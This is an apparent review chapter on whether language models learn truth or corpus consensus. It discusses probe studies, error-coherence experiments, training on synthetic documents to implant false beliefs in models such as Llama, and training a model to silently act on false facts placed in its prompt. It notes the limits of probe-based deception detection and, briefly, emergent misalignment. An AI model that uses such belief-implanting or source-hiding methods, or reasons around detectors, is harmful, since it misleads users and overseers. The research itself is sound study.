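In the toy world, the correct attribute for a subject is the one that most often follows it, because the tokens have no other meaning. The direction the model learns therefore tracks the most common pairing in the training data. If that data had paired France with Lima in 99% of examples and with random cities in the rest, the model would have learned the same kind of direction, with "France, Lima" on the true side.

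However, the right attribute can stand out even when it follows its subject less than half the time. With 512 attributes and ρ = 0.1, it appears about 10% of the time, while each wrong attribute appears only about 0.2% of the time. This is because the errors are spread across many attributes, as they were among the witnesses who named different suspects.

Whether a true-or-false bit helps a model predict real text depends on whether falsehoods cluster in that text. Ravfogel and colleagues tried to measure this with a collection of articles in which annotators had marked each event as having happened or not. Of the events that annotators labeled with certainty, 2.09% were "certain-false". If the false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false with a probability of 0.0209² = 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

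This argument needs labels that show whether a text is true, but *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the annotators judged each event "based solely on the provided text", without using outside knowledge. In the true sentence "The army did not attack the town", the attack counts as certain-false because the sentence denies it. In a false report that the army did attack, the attack would count as certain-true. The texts are also introductory sections of Wikipedia articles, according to *MAVEN* (2020), which describes how the collection was made, and not news reports, as Ravfogel and colleagues call them. Most of them are presumably accurate.

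The count therefore shows that denials cluster within encyclopedia articles, which is unsurprising, since an article about a cancelled expedition will mention several things that didn't happen. The count provides no evidence for the hypothesis, though the hypothesis may well be right. A website that promotes one conspiracy theory often promotes others, and a careful reference work is careful throughout.

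### Truthful personas

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers another explanation. It proposes that truthful sources share recognisable features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can then group these sources into a "truthful persona", infer from a passage whether its writer belongs to the group, and use that to predict the text that follows. This would let a model connect a medical agency's statements about vaccines with a newspaper's statements about elections, although neither source covers both subjects reliably.

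Joshi and colleagues' first evidence came from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model. Before Alpaca began to answer a TruthfulQA question, a probe on its activations could predict whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) was about 65%, somewhat better than guessing. They suggest that the probe relied on the question's style or its false assumptions.

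After further training on truthful answers to some of the questions, Alpaca answered 74% of other, unrelated questions truthfully, up from 39%, according to an automatic judge. Training on untruthful answers lowered the share to 10%. Knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality can't help with a question about climate, so Joshi and colleagues infer that the training changed which persona the model adopted. But many of the questions rest on a false assumption, so the model may have improved partly by learning to answer "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, people judged 54% of the answers truthful before training and 59% after training on truthful answers, a difference within the margin of error. Training on untruthful answers clearly lowered the figure, to 31%.

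To link personas to the training data, Joshi and colleagues trained four-layer models from scratch on equations. Each equation came from a named agent and used one of several invented operators. Every operator had two meanings, for example addition and subtraction, so that the same operator could turn 3 and 2 into either 5 or 1. They chose at random which meaning to call true. In one version of the data, two agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no group of truthful agents.

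When the training data contained a truthful group of agents, probes fitted on half the operators were better at predicting whether the model would answer truthfully on the other half. Given examples of a new agent using the true meanings of three operators, the model also predicted that the agent would use the true meaning of a fourth. Without a truthful group in the data, it predicted the false meaning, apparently because the most similar agent in the data had used that one.

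Joshi and colleagues used probes to recover both answers from the model's activations, whichever agent was speaking. The probes were right at least 92% of the time for the true answer and at least 79% for the false one, compared with less than 50% for answers to unrelated operations. The model apparently computed both answers and then output the one that matched the agent. Something like this might explain why one probe can recover the literal truth from a large model's activations and another can recover the answer that a role requires.

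The experiment also shows a limit of the persona account. The meaning that counted as "true" was chosen at random and the two groups were the same size, so nothing in the equations showed which group was right, just as nothing in Wu and colleagues' equations showed which symbol meant "true". Real text is less balanced, and truthful sources may have other things in common. Joshi and colleagues caution that the shared features could be superficial, and they define truthful text as text consistent with what most experts in a field agree on. A model could therefore recognise the style of expert consensus and still be wrong where the experts are wrong.

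Ravfogel and colleagues regard their hypothesis as a simple, measurable version of the persona account, but their toy model works without stylistic clues. Its only evidence about whether the second statement is true is whether the first matches what it has memorised. This is harder than relying on style, and closer to how a historian judges an unfamiliar chronicle, by checking the claims that other sources cover and using the results to decide how far to trust the rest.

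Language models can learn to rely more on text that carries a marker of reliability. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers about them. The training data also included definitions linking aliases to names, with one random string marking definitions that agreed with the questions and answers and another marking those that did not. In a second round of training, the model learned definitions of new aliases, some with each marker. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable marker.

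The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, but it gives a model a way to do more than follow the majority view in its training data. If a model has learned that a source is usually right about matters it can check, it could give extra weight to that source's minority views on other matters. However, the model can only check a source against the rest of its training data, so it would also treat a source that shared the data's mistakes as reliable.

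### Scattered errors and pairwise comparisons

These experiments provide little evidence about how much it matters whether errors in the training text are scattered or shared. The difference also affects measurement, because when errors are scattered, a model can recover the truth without giving the truth any extra probability.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a model can be more accurate than the sources it learned from. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts as reported by simulated experts, who each knew only some of the facts and made independent errors on the rest. With 100 experts who were each right 20% of the time, the model's most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. When the researchers instead sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. *Transcendence* (2024) proves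 that, for a single expert who sometimes answers at random, always choosing the most probable answer removes the random errors. In both cases the model reproduces the frequencies in its training text, and the right answer is the most probable only because the errors are spread over different wrong answers.

Abreu and colleagues note that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions, which voting can't remove. A model may still do well if people write mostly about what they know. In further simulations, the model reached high accuracy even when each expert knew only a tenth or a hundredth of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept to their own subjects.

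The splitting of wrong answers is a serious problem for a common test, which shows a model a right and a wrong answer and checks which it finds more probable. Suppose half the answers to a problem in the training text are right and the other half are wrong. A model that merely matches these frequencies will score as follows:

| Number of different wrong answers | Probability of the right answer | Probability of each wrong answer | Right answer beats one wrong answer | Right answer's share of the total |
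|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Always | 50% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Always | 50% |

In the last two rows the pairwise test gives a perfect score to a model with no preference for truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, replaces it with a summed share, which counts every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

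summed share = P(right answer) / [P(right answer) + the sum of P(wrong answer) over all possible wrong answers]

When half the training solutions are right, a score of 50% means the model has only matched that frequency. The measure works only if the researcher can list all the possible errors, so it suits artificial mathematics much better than natural text.

### One wrong rule against many different mistakes

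Krestnikov trained models from scratch on step-by-step solutions to algebra, arithmetic and calculus problems. Every problem in his main corpus appeared with one right solution and one wrong one. In one version, the errors were random slips. Simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x gives 2x + 15, but a wrong solution might make a mistake in the subtraction and end with 2x + 11. In the other, the errors were coherent, because all wrong solutions to the same type of problem used the same wrong rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which always gives 2x + 5 here.

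At 86 million parameters, the right solutions held 59.0% of the probability against random errors and 48.8% against coherent ones. The model gave the truth extra weight when the alternatives were unpredictable, but none when they followed a single rule. A second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once with either a right or a wrong solution, produced nearly the same result at that size:

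| Parameters | Main corpus, random errors: pairwise accuracy | Main corpus, random errors: summed share | Second corpus, random errors: summed share | Second corpus, coherent errors: summed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

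The first two columns show that pairwise accuracy can be misleading. At 26 million parameters, the model gave the right solution a higher probability than a given wrong one 89% of the time, but the right solution received less than half of the total probability.

The summed share is biased downward in small models, which give some probability to wrong answers because they are bad at mathematics. In a control experiment, Krestnikov trained models on a corpus with no errors, where the share should have been 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. The low scores near the top of the table are therefore weak evidence that small models favour falsehood.

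The results for coherent errors come close to a direct test of the isolation objection's claim that training would work as well on false text as on true text if the two were equally regular, and in this setting the claim appears to be correct. When Krestnikov made coherent errors the majority, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were. A pairwise comparison is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer. Similarly, models did not favour the original version of Wikipedia text over a version in which he had consistently swapped the names of people and places.

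Right solutions kept an advantage even when random errors outnumbered them. With four random errors for every right solution, a model that only matched frequencies would give the right solution 20% of the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 36%. So a model can give the truth more probability than its share of the training text.

Krestnikov found an exception in a separate series of experiments, where he used a different kind of wrong rule that relied on a single stored constant. This rule was as regular as the others, yet the model with 86 million parameters gave 55.6% of the probability to the right answers over the rule's answers, and smaller models gave the right answers more. He does not know which property of the rule made the difference. Most of the coherent rules he tried did as well as the truth, but this exception shows that a rule's coherence does not guarantee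 that result.

### The retreat from compression

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. A model's loss on a text is also the number of bits needed to encode that text using the model's predictions, so training favours the shortest description of the text. The rules of algebra take little space to store and cover every right solution. Random errors must each be stored separately, whereas a coherent wrong rule takes up about as little space as the right one. On this account, training favours true answers over false ones only when the false ones are hard to compress.

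On this account, the truth's advantage should grow steadily as the false system becomes more complicated. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that pairwise accuracy rose from about 47% to 88% as the number of wrong rules rose from one to ten. But more rules also mean more possible wrong answers, so accuracy would have risen even if the models had no preference. The summed share of the right solutions fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. A second series, which increased the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64, did not show the predicted rise either. At 86 million parameters, the share fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%.

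In the current version, Krestnikov withdraws three claims: that the preference depends gradually on how long the false system takes to describe, that it exists at every size, and that models do worse than chance against coherent errors. The worse-than-chance result turned out to occur because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. He still offers compression as an interpretation of the contrast between random and coherent errors, but no longer claims that the experiments demonstrate it.

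Predictability now looks like a better explanation. In a further experiment, each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the right answer plus one of ten stored numbers. A rule based on the digits of the problem determined which number to add. Krestnikov varied only how hard this rule was to learn, and compared the results with errors chosen at random. For models with 474 million parameters, the shares were:

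| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Right answer's summed share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From three digits of the problem | 48.8% |
| From two digits | 49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.4% |

The model could learn the one-digit rule well and the others less well. When it could predict the error, it favored the true answer less than 50% of the time. The pattern for random and one-digit errors also held in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

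The experiment doesn't establish that the models came to favour the false system. Compared with only the wrong answer that the one-digit rule selected, the right answer still held 65% of the probability. The rest of the shortfall came from other wrong answers on the list. Learning the rule may have made the model less confident about multiplication in general, and Krestnikov did not save the outputs that would distinguish this from a shift towards the false rule. The different versions of the corpus also contained different problems. A rule that is easier to predict is usually easier to compress too, so the experiment doesn't refute the compression account.

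### From small models to large ones

Some of these findings do not depend on a model's size. Inferring a true-or-false bit helps prediction because truths and falsehoods cluster in the text, so any model trained on such text could benefit from it. The toy model also shows that prediction alone can produce a truth direction, which was in doubt because of the isolation objection.

It is much less certain that large models acquire their truth directions in this way. The toy world has one relation and one kind of error, so a single direction is enough. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that in larger models these directions appear in earlier layers for factual statements than for reasoning, which suggests that more than one process is involved. A model's size and design can also change the result. On Krestnikov's main corpus, the advantage of truth over random errors appeared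 only in the largest of his four models. In a later test, a 413-million-parameter model with GPT-2's older design scored 51.2%, while one of about the same size with a newer design scored 56.8%. Finding no preference for truth in a small model is therefore poor evidence about a large one.

The experiments also measured different things. Ravfogel and colleagues found a direction in activations, but the errors in their training text were scattered. Krestnikov compared scattered errors with coherent ones, but measured only the probabilities of answers. His models might represent the difference between right and wrong solutions and still give both the same probability, as a model should if half its training solutions are wrong. Joshi and colleagues' experiments with equations make this likely, since their models represented both answers at once.

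The most important difference from real text may be that artificial errors have so few consequences. A wrong rule for expanding brackets can be used in thousands of algebra problems without contradicting any other fact, whereas a false belief about medicine or engineering tends to have consequences that contradict it. Krestnikov added possible contradictions to the coherent but false solutions by including steps that checked the result in another way. The right solution then scored higher than the wrong one in 71% of pairs at 3.5 million parameters, up from 47%, and in 61% at 86 million, up from 51%. He did not measure the summed share for these models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But we would expect an improvement if a corpus can expose a shared error through its links to other claims, as the hospital records did for Smith.

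## False facts implanted by training documents

Krestnikov's models learned only from text he wrote for them, so a wrong rule for expanding brackets contradicted little else they had learned. A model already trained on a large share of the internet has learned much more that a new falsehood could contradict. Researchers can train such a model further on text that asserts different kinds of falsehood and find out which kinds it still adopts.

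### Writing a false world

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described a way to implant false facts in a model and tried it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with false advice about baking cakes. Safety researchers want such a method partly to study how a model behaves when it is mistaken about its situation. Later that year, Slocum, Minder and colleagues, in *Believe It or Not*, refined the method and tested it much more thoroughly.

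The researchers first write a "universe context", several paragraphs that describe a world in which the false claim is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. This helps settle questions that the claim alone would leave open, such as whether a year is still the same length if gravity weakens with the cube of distance. A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposes specific documents of each type, then writes and revises them. The researchers mix the resulting 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model being tested to predict the next token in both.

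This stage uses no ratings or automatic checks, so whatever the model learns about the claim comes from predicting text. But most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been through post-training and so isn't a text-only model.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, one at a time, and sorted them by how plausible the model should find them:

| Grade | Claims | Example |
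|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

The knowledge cutoff is the date when the model's original training text ends. That text included reports that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, but nothing about the fall of Assad.

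### Using the claim and defending it

The researchers use "belief depth" to mean how much an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. Part of belief depth is whether the model uses the claim when the prompt doesn't mention it. To test this, they trained a model to accept that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The claim affects the maintenance estimate only because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the fact.

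Models trained on the documents mostly used the implanted claims, even in estimates several steps removed from them. The inverse-cube law, for instance, affected a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. When the researchers made the documents less varied but kept their number at 40,000, the models answered direct questions about the claim just as before but used it less elsewhere.

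A model can also use a claim because it has been told to. The researchers wrote persuasive prompts asserting the same claims to a model that had not been trained on the documents, and it used them almost as widely. They then challenged both kinds of model. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a passage that stated the claim, or had a second model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. One replied that Kansas voters had in fact rejected the amendment, with 59% against. The model trained on documents quibbled about a detail of the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

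Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it produce up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case it mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. Models rarely switched between the implanted claim and the true one while reasoning. The researchers suggest that training in reasoning does little to reward models for questioning what they have already learned.

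Belief in the egregious claims was weaker throughout. When the researchers showed a model full descriptions of the true world and the false one and asked which was more likely, it seldom chose the false one for these claims. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief*, which repeats some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, suggests that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. For example, the model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

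### Standard and adversarial probes

Slocum and colleagues then fitted an ordinary truth probe to the model's activations on 200 statements that put things in the right or wrong category, such as calling an airline a company or a plant. They applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims, each presented once with the true answer and once with the implanted false one. A question counted as evidence of belief only if the probe scored the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

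This usually happened for most of the claims, and the main exceptions were the most egregious ones. So the direction that separates true from false in ordinary statements now matched the new documents, even though the facts about Kansas had not changed.

But the prompted models produced nearly the same probe readings, and they dropped the claims under pressure. A standard probe therefore can't be used to distinguish a claim that a model will defend from one that it makes only because of its prompt. In other experiments, truth directions similarly followed the role a model was playing.

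The researchers therefore tried to find a direction that would expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kind of documents for both, and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They fitted a probe to the real truth values on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each topic. They call the probe adversarial because its training data includes many implanted falsehoods labelled "false". They included the implanted true claims to keep the probe from simply learning to recognise synthetic documents.

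This probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, including some that the standard probe had classified as true. It detected none of the falsehoods about events after the cutoff, and only two of the five about events shortly before it.

The post-cutoff result is weak evidence about whether the model tracks truth, because the model had no evidence about those events except the invented documents. (The published list of false claims also includes an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025 that really took place, so either the list contains an error or that claim wasn't false.) The pre-cutoff events are more informative, because the original training text reported what happened. For three of the five, the probe found no usable sign that the model still distinguished the invention from the facts. However, some of these events are obscure. One is the supposed death of the last speaker of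 Jedek, a language of the Malay Peninsula that a model with 8 billion parameters may never have learned much about.

Slocum and colleagues warn that a model could represent two claims differently and still accept both, so it didn't necessarily disbelieve the claims that the probe detected. When they broke the probe's direction down into more recognisable components, some concerned falsehood, such as one that responds to conspiracy theories, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal and expected. The invented documents use words like "surprising" far more often than web pages do, so the probe may partly have been detecting that a claim was presented as a surprise.

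Training on a narrow subject also leaves its own traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied five of the same claims, including those about cakes and Kansas. In related tests, Slocum and colleagues could detect the subject of the documents in a model's activations even while it processed unrelated web pages. Mixing in ordinary text weakens these traces, but they left it out to save computation when they trained the model for the adversarial probe. The implanted true claims should have left similar traces, so the traces are a less likely explanation of the probe's success, but the worry about tone remains.

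In another test, the researchers told models that someone had recently trained them on false information and asked what it was. Without the added web text, the models sometimes named the implanted claim, but they named it about as often when told that the information was true. Naming the claim was therefore a trace of the training that could easily be mistaken for disbelief.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes that checking whether training has implanted a belief in a model is much the same problem as checking whether the model has any beliefs at all.

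### Cakes and gravity

The claims about cakes and gravity should help separate the three things a model might be following. Both claims are false and contradict most text, but they differ in how much else would have to be false if they were true.

If cakes baked best at 450°F, a great many recipes would be wrong, but most of chemistry and nearly all of history could stay as they are. Gravity is connected to far more. Suppose the Sun's pull on a planet at distance r is proportional to 1/rⁿ. On a circular orbit, the time the planet takes to go round is then proportional to

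r^((n + 1)/2)

Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Under an inverse-square law of gravity (n = 2), its year should last 5.2^1.5 = 11.9 Earth years, which is what astronomers observe. Under an inverse-cube law (n = 3), it should last 5.2² = 27 years. Every table of planetary periods is therefore evidence against the inverse-cube law, even if the table doesn't mention gravity.

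| What the model follows | Cakes at 450°F | Inverse-cube gravity |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Reject | Reject |
| Coherence with everything else learned | Accept | Reject |
| Corpus consensus | Depends on the balance of documents | Depends on the balance of documents |

The first row fits these results badly. Models used both claims in their work, and training reversed the standard probe's classification of most of the 24. The adversarial probe still separated most of the falsehoods from the truths, which someone who thinks that models track truth could cite as evidence that the information survived. It may have survived for some claims, but the probe needed labels to find the direction, and we don't know that the model uses it.

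Coherence explains these results better. The model trained on the false cake claim applied it consistently and defended it at length, whereas the model trained on the inverse-cube law contradicted itself. Before training, Slocum and colleagues also measured how probable the model found the false answer to multiple-choice questions about each claim. On most of their tests, this probability explained around 60% of the variation between claims in how well the implanting worked. The comparison between cakes and gravity is weaker than it looks because it rests on a few examples. The researchers also graded both claims as egregious, so their averages for that grade don't show whether the cake claim was more firmly implanted.

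A model that followed coherence should also adjust its other beliefs to fit a new one. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to look for such adjustments. For example, a model trained on the false claim that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025 should assign a higher probability to publishers updating astronomy textbooks in 2026. In a model with 3 billion parameters, related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs shifted too. In a model with 8 billion parameters, unrelated beliefs stayed largely the same, but related ones didn't always shift as expected.

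The results also give considerable support to the view that models learn the consensus of their training text. The models began to accept claims after somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and their acceptance of the egregious claims kept rising with more. We would expect this if new documents had to outweigh old ones, since there is more text about gravity than about a golfer's contract. But the number of documents can't fully explain the results, because the internet surely contains more than 40,000 pages that give the usual temperature for baking a cake. The last documents in training must have had more influence than the earlier ones.

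The results suggest that a model follows its most recent training text unless that text clashes badly with what it learned before. When the two clash badly, the model follows the new text in some settings and the old text in others. This behavior reflects some mixture of consensus and coherence, but the experiments can't show how much of each, because the claims that clash with the most other knowledge also tend to be the ones that the most text contradicts.

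Better-matched claims could help show whether consensus, in the narrow sense of explicit statements, or coherence protects a model from false facts. A film star's date of birth appears on a huge number of pages, but hardly anything depends on it. If consensus protects the model, that date should be harder to change than the fact that honeybees can't break the sound barrier, which is rarely stated but is implied by a great deal of biology and physics. If coherence protects it, the fact about bees should be harder to change. The false claim that honeybees can break the sound barrier is one of the nine egregious claims, the grade most resistant to implanting. So is the claim that lightning forms perfect triangles and circles, which few writers have probably bothered to deny. This favours coherence slightly, but nobody has run the comparison with the number of contrary documents held fixed.

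### What a person would believe

Counting the Kansas result against a model may seem unfair, because a person who read thousands of news reports, textbooks and academic papers saying that the amendment had passed would probably believe it too, and nobody would say they didn't care about the truth.

The calculation about witnesses supports this up to a point. Suppose each document raises the odds of the claim by only 1%. If the documents were independent, 40,000 of them would multiply the odds by 1.01 to the power of 40,000, a number with 173 digits. That would be enough to overcome almost any prior doubt, even about gravity. But all the documents come from one universe context, so they amount to a single, unreliable witness. A reasonable reader's verdict therefore depends on whether they notice the common source.

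When asked, the original Llama model rated the documents on many of the topics as obviously machine-written, but it still adopted their claims during training. Slocum and colleagues also tried putting a notice at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. When asked about such a document, the model easily recognised that it was untrustworthy. Yet the notices reduced belief in the egregious claims and had little or no effect on belief in the others.

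A careful person would not have responded like this, because a document that announces its own falsity should leave the odds that its claims are true unchanged, or lower them. People sometimes remember a claim and forget that it came from a bad source, but someone who met the warning 40,000 times would be unlikely to forget it. Replacing the invented experts and institutions cited in the documents with real ones, or removing them, made no clear difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had found that models can learn to give more weight to text with a marker of reliability, but in their experiments earlier training had shown the models which marker to trust.

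Documents that agreed closely with the universe context and stated its claims directly were better at implanting false facts than vaguer ones. How realistic the documents looked mattered much less. This evidence suggests that what a model learns from next-token training depends on what a text asserts and how consistent its assertions are with each other, and very little on reasons to distrust the source.

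One instruction did block the claims. The researchers trained a model on conversations with a prompt saying that the facts were false but that the model must pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. They think the training had changed how the model plays a part, not what it says otherwise. So a notice that lets the model recognise a text as false may not be enough. The notice has to change what the model must do to predict that text.

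A person can also check a claim without reading. Anyone who doubts the new temperature can bake a cake at it and see whether it burns. The nearest thing a language model has is a search tool, which gives it more text. When Slocum and colleagues showed a trained model accurate search results, its belief in the implanted claim fell sharply, but false search results moved an untrained model about as far in the other direction. Search results could therefore correct a model's beliefs, as BonJour would have wanted, but they could mislead it about as easily.

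### False facts placed in the prompt

Slocum and colleagues had to train a new model for each claim. In 2026, Sutradhar and Roger tried to produce a single model that would treat any false fact in its prompt as true. They generated documents about thousands of false facts and trained Qwen3-8B on them, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then put new facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

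To see whether the models still rejected such facts internally, Sutradhar and Roger translated their activations into words. They counted how many of the ten most prominent words at each position were ones like "false" or "wrong", just after the model had read the fact:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Average number of "false" words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
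| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | Another false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept facts in the tag | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept facts in the tag | True | 0.010 |

Training on documents about a falsehood removed the signs of rejection for that falsehood but left many of them for other falsehoods. Training on the tag removed them even for falsehoods that were not in the training data. The researchers also put false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection in the prompt, both with and without the tag. In the trained models, the count was at most 0.01 with the tag and just over 0.3 without it. Only the tag differed, so the signal must have depended on whether the model had learned to accept text in that position.

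The model accepted the false facts less firmly than its activations suggest. When a user objected twice, the trained model kept to the false fact in only 47% of conversations, compared with fewer than 1% for the original model. Further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag raised this to 55%. That reward was close to what the researchers were measuring, so it may have taught the model to leave out the source without strengthening its acceptance of the fact. The method mostly failed in a larger model with 27 billion parameters. That model acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but at least 80% of the time it either mentioned the prompt or the tag, or didn't act on the fact at all.

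Training on documents about one falsehood also made models more likely to treat unrelated invented things as real, which none of the three readings would predict. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including some they had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. The original model gave these inventions an average probability of 0.01 of being real. After training on a single unrelated false fact, the average was 0.34. The probabilities for real things stayed as high as before, and the models still classified most famous fictions, such as Hogwarts, as fictional. Thousands of confident documents about things that don't exist had apparently taught the models, more generally, that an unfamiliar name might well belong to something real.

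## Superseded science and common misconceptions: where the texts were wrong

Ordinary text already contains many false claims that their writers believed, unlike the false facts that researchers invent and implant in models. Some are popular misconceptions, which reference books correct. Others are mistakes that nearly all the experts of a period shared, like the belief that Uranus was the outermost planet. Both kinds can help show whether a model follows the facts or what most people wrote.

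### Popular misconceptions

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a false belief. One is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" Probably nothing happens, but many people think it causes arthritis. Lin and colleagues called such errors "imitative falsehoods", because a model that predicts human text well will tend to repeat them.

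The best model tested on the TruthfulQA benchmark, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same design, as we would expect if models that predict text better also reproduce its errors better. But the researchers selected more than half of the questions by trying them on GPT-3 and dropping those it usually got right. The smallest models also avoided falsehoods partly by giving answers too vague to be false.

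Later models do much better, for several reasons. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came with post-training on human ratings. The questions and answers have been on the internet since 2021, so newer models may have learned them directly. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right answer in the multiple-choice version about 80% of the time without using the question, and Lin's team released a corrected version.

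Even early models represented more than their answers showed. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to TruthfulQA answers in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model. The best probe separated right answers from wrong ones about 83% of the time. When they shifted Alpaca's activations along the directions they had found, its share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Wen and colleagues later searched for coherent answers without using any labels, and their method did well on the same questions.

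Neither result shows that a model can follow the facts against expert consensus. Lin and colleagues took most of their correct answers from sources such as Wikipedia, and many web pages debunk popular myths. A direction that tracks the more careful part of the training text could therefore classify these answers correctly. To separate the facts from expert consensus, we need to test claims that experts also got wrong.

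### Past beliefs in a modern model

Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues collected errors of this kind for *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They chose ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five typical characters, such as a Renaissance adviser. For each, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed. Darwin's include "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", about a substance that physicists once thought filled space. The model also wrote 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. For Darwin, one such statement could be that earthworms have backbones.

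The researchers fitted a truth probe on Marks and Tegmark's simple factual statements and applied it to Llama 3.3 70B. Before any role-play, the average scores were:

| Kind of statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| True, and accepted at the time | 0.41 |
| False, but believed at the time | −1.10 |
| False, and rejected at the time | −0.97 |

The probe scored the old beliefs slightly lower than the other falsehoods. This counts against the idea that a truth direction only reflects how often people have asserted something, because writers asserted for decades that the aether existed, while hardly anyone has claimed that earthworms have backbones.

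A second probe was 95.2% accurate at distinguishing falsehoods people had believed from those they had rejected, so the model does represent the difference. The cosine between that probe's direction and the truth direction was −0.003, which means they were almost exactly perpendicular. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the model represents "believed then" and "true" as separate properties. The conclusion is probably right, but the average scores support it better than the cosine does, because Ying and colleagues found that probes with a cosine near zero can still give almost the same scores.

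The researchers then made the model play each character and measured how far the old beliefs moved towards "true", on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often it stood by the claim. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated ways.

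| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Defends the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training, a more thorough method, trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's outlook and then to describe itself as that character. It also made the model deny modern discoveries more often.

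The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it doesn't concern Darwin's or Curie's beliefs. Its rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the other two figures in the row cover a wider range of falsehoods. Training on bad medical advice moved the score for Holocaust denial more than a quarter of the way from "false" to "true", although the training provided no evidence about the Holocaust, and neither the facts nor the consensus in the text about it had changed. The model's scores and behaviour didn't change together. The scores for neutral statements hardly moved, even though the model also defended false versions of those when challenged.

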